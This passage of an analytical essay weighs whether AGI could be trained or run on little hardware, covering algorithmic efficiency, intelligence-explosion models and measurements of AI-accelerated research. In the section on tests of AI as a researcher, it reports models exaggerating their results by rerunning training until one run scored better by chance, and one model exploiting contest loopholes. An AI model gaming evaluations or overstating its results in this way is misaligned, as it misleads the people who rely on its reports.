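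Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count better algorithms among the main difficulties in checking whether countries keep agreements on AI development. Another difficulty is distributed training, in which several modest clusters in different places work together on one model. A government might therefore have to watch data centres that look too small to matter.

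Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them onto a few hard drives, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. He concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models instead of trying to contain them later. In the meantime, he recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying it. Distillation strengthens this case, because a model too big for a small cluster today may soon have a student model that fits on one card.

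Byrnes doubts that hardware controls can do much. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects that once researchers know how to build brain-like AGI, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, knowing where every giant data centre is would help only slightly. The dangerous work would be small experiments that researchers publish freely, and he thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate these that the idea isn't worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against large language models could win support for the researchers trying to replace them.

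His pessimism depends on his estimate of training compute. Greenblatt expects early versions of the new paradigm to be inefficient. If so, the first might need a thousand H100s to train, and keeping track of chips could still reveal who was able to build it. The controls would then delay it, though perhaps by only a few years.

A common reply to worries about cheap AI, made by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown in 2023, is that large companies will stay ahead because they benefit from the same efficiencies. A better algorithm that lets a small group match an existing capability also lets a company with a huge data centre reach a new one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the leader's compute will be about three years behind. The company would have that long to find the dangers of each new capability and prepare defences,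 such as fixing the software flaws that its AI discovers.

Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Anyone may therefore be able to download a model with similar capabilities to a leading closed one within months. The gap is weak evidence of how far behind a hobbyist would be at training, because many of the open models come from companies with large clusters of their own.

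A lead also helps only if defence is possible. A company with a better AI may be able to protect computer networks from a weaker one, but may not be able to stop someone using the weaker one to design a pathogen. A cap on large training runs would erode the lead, because it would hold back the companies in monitored data centres while everyone else kept catching up to that limit.

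## Whether AI can find the savings itself

People have found most of the savings so far, and few people can do this kind of research. If AI could do it, a company could run thousands of automated researchers on chips it already owns. Each improvement that reduced the compute the AI needs would let the same chips run more of these researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. This is the argument for a software intelligence explosion. If it is right, the compute needed for a given capability could fall much faster than any yearly rate measured so far.

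Some of the early savings might be mundane. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* suggests that AI could check training code for mistakes, which people often miss because models can learn despite them. It could also write tools that show more clearly what is happening during a training run. But the number of bugs is limited, and whether progress would keep accelerating after these early savings depends on how quickly further savings become harder to find.

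### Why the number 1 matters

Economists summarise this with a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

The value r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Efficiency therefore rises by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, and that they take a year to double the total research done so far. If r is 1.3, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.3, or about 2.5. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but there are now 2.5 times as many researchers, so they finish in about ten months. If r is 0.7, the number of researchers grows by a factor of only 1.6, and the next doubling takes about 15 months.

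| r | Length of the first five doublings of research | Total time | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 15, 18, 22 and 28 months | 7.9 years | 11-fold |
| 1 | 12 months each | 5 years | 32-fold |
| 1.3 | 12, 10, 8, 6 and 5 months | 3.4 years | 91-fold |

Progress continues but keeps slowing down if the value is below 1, and keeps speeding up if it is above 1. At 1.3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than five and a half years, but something such as a physical limit or a shortage of ideas would stop the process before then.

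Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects estimates from studies of past software progress, which give 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Karthik Tadepalli, who wrote that paper at the research organisation GovAI, argues that a high r isn't enough, because AI can't yet do every part of AI research. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a chip produces on that share.

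An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks and do less work on each.

Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute, and assumes that each doubling automates about 60% of the research that people still had to do. The resulting return on research is 3.45 for capability, and anything above 1 is enough.

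Efficiency only just passes. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, which are the right way to compare growth rates, this gives

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each. The capability condition held in 85% of them, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

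An explosion in this sense could also be slow. If r were exactly 1.07 in the earlier example, the doubling time would fall from 12 months to six over about ten years.

The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

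The value of r depends heavily on which of the earlier estimates of training efficiency is used. It would be 2.7 with Ho's best guess of a tenfold saving each year, but about 0.1 with only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at every scale. The low figure is probably too pessimistic if Davidson is right that scale dependence has little effect on measurements made every few months.

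*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI engineers say AI tools help them, the paper estimates that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but has been rising.

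### Tests of AI as a researcher

Epoch AI has directly tested whether AI can invent a better way to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training method. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, or four months on one chip, and no internet access.

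GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Its method made training much slower, and the figure would be 35% if that were ignored. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company using these models for research would have to check everything they reported, which would reduce the time saved.

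Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, though it fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. AI therefore seems to have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out. However, the test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

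AI does better when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 set a record in a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single A100, an older data-centre chip. It was also unusually good at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares research to picking apples that hang at different heights, in which AI can reach only the lower ones. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, people contributed deep improvements such as the Muon training method, which cut the time by 21%. AI has helped with several recent improvements. On a separate task, speeding up part of a protein-prediction program on a chip, an AI system beat the best human version by more than 15%. Experts thought it had used much the same strategy as the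 best people but carried it out better.

These contests are the closest evidence on whether AI can find savings for someone with one chip, and so far the gains are small. In a similar contest that Prime Intellect uses to test AI agents, the latest claimed record cuts training steps from 3,290 to 2,600, or 21%. Fitting today's largest training run on a gaming card would require about a millionfold saving, or roughly 60 such improvements in a row.

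### Measurements inside the companies

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an 11-week study of this at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, in which METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

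The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

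METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other AI developers.

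Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at research progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on the progress it expects from future models. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

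The "if" matters because a company could double its pace even if r were well below 1. When AI first becomes useful, it adds many new researchers, and progress speeds up. One year of faster progress can't show whether it will keep speeding up, because that depends on how many more of these researchers the resulting savings make it possible to run.

Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own research in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Each assessment relied mainly on a company's own index, so differences between the tests could explain part of the disagreement. The companies may also differ in how much they use AI for research.

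OpenAI has reported that AI agents in its research organisation do 3.1 working days of work for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This figure doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result. GPT-5.6 Sol also post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports. Still, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts these models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

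### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. A company with a million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips might have far more ideas than it could try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Small tests aren't always a good substitute for large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

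One way to represent this, proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, is

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute is fixed, ten times as much research labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 13 times as fast. The speedup would be much larger if the researchers also had more chips.

Tadepalli's simulations leave out experiments altogether, and including them could change the result. Suppose that compute for experiments has grown 3.3-fold a year, like the total stock of AI chips. With Greenblatt's exponents, past research input then grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.01 a year instead of 0.86. On fixed hardware only labour can grow, so the value to compare with 1 becomes

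0.55 × 0.92 / 1.01 = 0.50

The process would therefore gradually stop. With Ho's tenfold yearly saving in place of 0.92, the value is about 1.25, and progress would still accelerate.

Compute for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration at Anthropic. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace, but doubling the pace on fixed hardware takes 3.5 times as much labour. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have improved if it had bought no more chips.

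Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical still. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up their present pace, because ideas get harder to find. Better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than the one between 9% and 15%. The essay, published in September, also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, is good evidence against that point, but it doesn't refute the claim that resources have to keep growing.

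The parts of the system that AI can't improve also limit the savings. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing almost no compute, the total falls by only about half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that such limits will produce temporary spurts of progress.

One reply to the argument about experiments is that a training method that needs a tenth of the compute also cuts the compute needed for many experiments by the same factor. If efficiency gains increased the effective compute for experiments by the same factor as the number of researchers, the value in the calculation above would rise from 0.50 to 0.91. This reply applies only to ideas that researchers can test at a fixed level of performance, because tests at the frontier keep getting larger.

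Better researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully, or find bugs before wasting a large run on them. Epoch AI suggests that AI could improve models by building better training tasks, an approach that might depend less on the scale of training. These replies are plausible, but nobody has measured how well automated researchers can compensate for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

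Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, leans towards thinking that compute will hold the process back, but still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

### From the largest data centre to one card

An explosion of this kind would begin inside the largest data centres. "Fixed hardware" in these models means that a company stops adding chips, but it would still have hundreds of thousands of them to run its automated researchers and test their ideas. Someone with one graphics card couldn't start the same process, because the card could run only a few good AI researchers at best and would have no capacity left for their experiments.

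That person might still benefit from the results. If progress cut the compute needed by five orders of magnitude at every scale, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would shrink to 10²² FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could do in about 18 months at its theoretical peak. But many savings found on large clusters might not carry over to small training runs, and companies might keep the methods secret. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report suggests that the company already treats such knowledge as a competitive advantage.

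The case for running AGI on one card would gain more. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can continue only if AI needs less and less computation to run at a given level of performance, and the weaker claim about hardware-light AGI requires the same trend. But the model assumes that efficiency can keep improving at the same rate forever, while a card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold only a limited amount of knowledge. An explosion might therefore stop at a system that still needs ten cards, or a thousand.

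Even if AI can find the savings itself, this might not produce AGI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI could become ever better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. The result would be very efficient AI that still couldn't do many people's jobs.

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on an explosion, since people could discover the brain's learning algorithm without one. Automated researchers might find it sooner, but the evidence so far is not very encouraging. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, but that doesn't include the shifts themselves. An r well below 1 would be a reason to expect slower progress with today's methods, but only weak evidence about how much hardware a different method would need.

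## Observations that would settle the dispute

One working system would prove that AGI can run on little hardware. If somebody released a program that did essentially all human intellectual work on one gaming graphics card, thousands of people could test it the same week. No number of failed attempts can prove that such a system is impossible, because the next attempt might succeed. Failures can only make success seem less likely, and how much less depends on how hard the teams tried and how much their ideas differed, since repeated failures of similar ideas add little evidence.

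The stronger claim, that small hardware could also train an AGI, would need more evidence than a working program. A finished model on one card might be a distilled copy of something a giant cluster produced. The developers would have to release their code and data so that others could repeat the training. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects training from a random start to adult human level to take perhaps a couple of weeks, so repeating it wouldn't take long if he is right.

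Until somebody builds such a system, the evidence has to be indirect.

### A new algorithm that wins on small machines

The most informative experiment would be a contest between a new learning algorithm and a Transformer. Both would get the same training material and the same small compute budget, say 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 at least five days. Both would also need equally careful tuning, since a badly tuned Transformer is easy to beat. Independent judges would test them on varied tasks, such as reading, recognising objects, controlling a simulated robot and learning an unfamiliar game from a few examples. Repeating the contest with a tenth and a hundredth of the budget would show whether any advantage grows with compute.

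How much compute a new algorithm saved would matter a great deal. Byrnes guesses that training an AGI would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/47,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Halving the compute would be an ordinary improvement, but cutting it by a factor of 1,000 on many kinds of task would be unprecedented for language models.

People who expect AGI to come from very large computers predict no such win. Byrnes expects one eventually, but he also thinks the new paradigm will look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence. Until then, he thinks it will likely be seen much as probabilistic programming is today, which has a few good benchmark results, some niche uses and enthusiastic supporters, but is ignored by most people. A few more years without a win would therefore be little evidence against his view.

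Greenblatt expects the first versions of the paradigm to be inefficient and to run on huge clusters. If the paradigm arrives, its first versions will show whether he or Byrnes was right.

Small contests can also miss good ideas. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A clear win would therefore be much stronger evidence than a loss. The tiny puzzle solvers have come closest to a win, but they beat larger models on only a few kinds of puzzle.

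### A small model without a teacher

Today's small models score well, but nobody outside the companies that train them knows how much of their ability came from larger models. Researchers could find out by training two copies of the same small network. One would learn from a large model's answers, as is usual. The other would learn only from text written before AI-generated writing became common, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks that an ordinary program can grade. No larger model would be allowed to write, choose or grade the second copy's training material.

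The amount of compute would also have to be small. A hundred H100s running for a month at their theoretical peak can do about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes seven times as much, so even a typical small model would need too much compute for this test.

The comparison matters more because, as Epoch AI points out, estimates of training compute typically leave out the small model's teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the teacher.

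If large computers are essential, the copy without a teacher should do much worse, especially on hard tasks. People who think AGI is far off would expect both copies to fail in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes would expect both to fall short of AGI because both are language models. If the copy without a teacher proved broadly capable, that result would support his claim about hardware but weaken his argument that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm.

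Entrants to BabyLM already train models on very little text, but the contest mainly tests grammar. Commercial developers have little reason to run the full comparison, since customers don't care how a model got its abilities. A university or a public research institute could run it.

### Whether language models take over AI research

If language models can do all AI research, it will be much harder to argue that AGI requires a different paradigm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines research as automatable when AI can, without human help, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Staff numbers would be a poor test of whether AI has reached that point, because companies might still employ people afterward.

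METR (2026) has tried a measurement that fits this definition. It compares what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in a contest to train a small language model quickly. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people become better value. If AI could fully replace the researchers, people would not be better value at any budget. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It spent more than $10,000 on agents in preliminary runs reported in July, and put their horizon between $0 and $3,000. So agents were competitive only on budgets that would buy about one such improvement.

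The early 2030s are a natural deadline because spending on compute can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond then. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Byrnes thinks language models will never manage such research, and wrote in 2025 that the question would probably be settled "quite soon". If research still depends on people in 2033, after several more years of rapid growth in compute, his case for a new paradigm will be much stronger. But that wouldn't show that the new paradigm needs little hardware to train or run.

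Success would have a less obvious effect on the hardware question, because it would remove one reason to look for another paradigm but also provide a vast number of researchers to look for one. If they searched for several years and found nothing that worked well on small machines, that would be the best evidence anyone is likely to get against AGI that needs little hardware. The evidence would be weaker if the researchers were good only at narrow optimisation, since they might overlook a radically different idea.

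### Old and new methods side by side

The MIT experiments suggested that most past efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, but the group's own runs were small, so it had to extrapolate far beyond them. Epoch AI spoke to Hans Gundlach, the lead author, and got the impression that the project was short of compute.

A first check, training an LSTM with 10²⁰ FLOP, would take little compute. The original LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that the larger LSTM would do only about as well as a Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, a 100-fold gap in compute. If the two scaling curves became parallel just beyond the tested range, the gap would be only about 20-fold. On one RTX 5090, the check would take longer than the theoretical five days for the LSTM run, because an LSTM processes text one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle,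 and because researchers would have to try several settings.

The next step is harder because an LSTM should need 7 × 10²² FLOP, or eight days on a hundred H100s, to match a Transformer trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. Finding the best settings at that size could take many such runs, which only a well-funded group could afford.

Comparing newer methods would be more useful for predicting the future. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* starts to do this, using compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han want someone to repeat the work at larger scales to see whether the savings from data or the savings from design depend more on compute.

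Reinforcement learning will be harder to test. Forethought notes that its main benefit is probably helping models with tasks unlike those they trained on, and that nobody has proposed a clear public measure of this. Reinforcement learning also comes after several other training stages, each of which could affect the result.

If the savings keep growing with scale, people who expect ordinary progress to reduce AGI's hardware needs to one card should become less confident. Forethought suggests that larger runs might make entirely new methods worthwhile, so progress could be faster than past trends imply, but those methods would mainly help people with large clusters. The result would not affect Byrnes's claim, which concerns a different paradigm.

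### Figures that companies could publish

AI companies could answer part of this question without new research. Davidson asks them to publish how well their newest algorithms perform with last year's training compute. He has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains. The gain at fixed compute should be only slightly lower if he is right that scale dependence barely inflates such figures, and much lower if most progress depends on scale.

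A measurement at about 10²² FLOP would be more useful for judging whether AGI could need little hardware, because it would show what a patient hobbyist gains. Companies test many ideas in small runs before using them in large ones, so they may already have suitable results.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also asks for other data, including the training compute of models released since 2024 and how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. It found no public data on the last of these. Companies may refuse to share such data for the same reason that Anthropic redacted METR's report.

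Outsiders can make a rougher estimate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses the scores of about 7,000 model versions, dating from 2022 to 2026, on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates a score limit that only the best models exceed. On four of the six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models also fitted newer ones, with an error below 2%. The limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising.

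This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that models trained with a fixed amount of pretraining compute haven't been getting much better at some kinds of task. Scores also stop rising when a benchmark becomes too easy, and counting only pretraining compute leaves out whatever compute developers used for reinforcement learning.

### Laboratories short of chips

Export controls have created a natural experiment in which researchers could compare how quickly Chinese and American laboratories reduce the compute needed for a given score. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of better algorithms, whether those limits come from energy, chip supply or regulation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers short of compute may instead look for methods that work well in small runs.

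The comparison would be hard to interpret. Chinese laboratories can borrow from American ones and use smuggled chips, so rapid progress wouldn't prove that scarcity had made them more inventive. They still have far more hardware than any small organisation. Neither result would be much evidence for or against Byrnes's view, since experiments with toy models need few chips.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose that a company randomly give some researchers more compute than others and measure how much each group discovers. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups couldn't be explained by better researchers getting more chips. But they note that checking whether the discoveries work at the largest scale would take as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations have.

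### Maps and simulations of the brain

Estimates of the brain's computation differ mainly because nobody knows which details of its cells matter. Researchers could find out by building a simulation of a brain circuit that learns as well as the real one, then removing details until it stops working. The number of operations in the simplest version that still worked would show how much computation the circuit requires. A single RTX 5090 could do the whole brain's arithmetic if each synapse needed one operation per second, but it would take about 480 cards if each needed 1,000.

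Byrnes would expect the low figure or a lower one. Someone who agrees with Erik De Schutter that the brain works because it is complicated would expect the simulation to fail after a few simplifications. Landgrebe and Smith would expect no computer model to reproduce human intelligence.

In 2024, an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. An RTX 5090 could update every synapse 1,000 times a second with less than a thousandth of its arithmetic capacity, so computing power isn't preventing a faithful simulation. The wiring map shows which cells are connected, but not how those connections change during learning. A simulated fly brain that learned realistically on a laptop would be encouraging for Byrnes, but he would still need the same result for a piece of mammalian cortex.

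### How far each result should change minds

The list below ranks observations by how much their most informative plausible result should change a fair-minded reader's view of whether AGI could need little hardware. The contest on small machines comes first because it tests this most directly. The last two rank low because companies may never publish the figures and borrowing makes the Chinese record hard to interpret.

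| Rank | Observation | Expected if AGI needs very large computers | Expected if a far cheaper algorithm exists | Expected if AGI is very far off or impossible | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New algorithm against Transformers at equal small compute | No broad win | A large win, perhaps only shortly before AGI | Wins on narrow tasks only | Puzzle solvers, on a few kinds of puzzle |
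| 2 | Small model trained without larger models | Much weaker than a distilled copy | Language models fall short, but a new kind of system succeeds | Fails in unfamiliar situations | BabyLM, mainly for grammar |
| 3 | Full automation of AI research by the early 2030s | Yes, or close to it | Not by language models, according to Byrnes | No | METR and Epoch AI measure partial progress |
| 4 | Old and new methods at larger scale | Savings keep growing with compute | Irrelevant to the new algorithm | No clear prediction | Patel and Han, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
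| 5 | Simulated brain circuits that learn | No clear prediction | Few operations per synapse | Simplified models fail | Wiring maps, but not the rules of learning |
| 6 | Company figures at fixed compute | Smaller gains than the headline rates | Irrelevant to the new algorithm | No clear prediction | Davidson has asked for them |
| 7 | Progress where chips are scarce | Slower, apart from borrowing | Little effect on small-scale research | No clear prediction | Export controls provide a rough test |

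A worked example shows why success and failure in the first test would have such different effects. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds of a claim:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) to the claim that small hardware could train an AGI. If the claim is true, the reader expects a 40% chance that a new algorithm will clearly beat Transformers on small machines within ten years. If it is false, the reader puts that chance at 4% rather than zero, because an algorithm could beat Transformers on small machines and still never lead to AGI. All three percentages are made up.

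A win would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 2.5, and the probability from 20% to 71%. Ten years without a win would have a smaller effect, lowering the odds to 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.96 = 0.16 and the probability to about 14%.

Now suppose AI takes over AI research early in the decade and searches thoroughly enough to have a 90% chance of producing a win if the claim were true. With the other numbers unchanged, failure would lower the odds to 0.25 × 0.10 / 0.96 = 0.026, a probability of about 2.5%.
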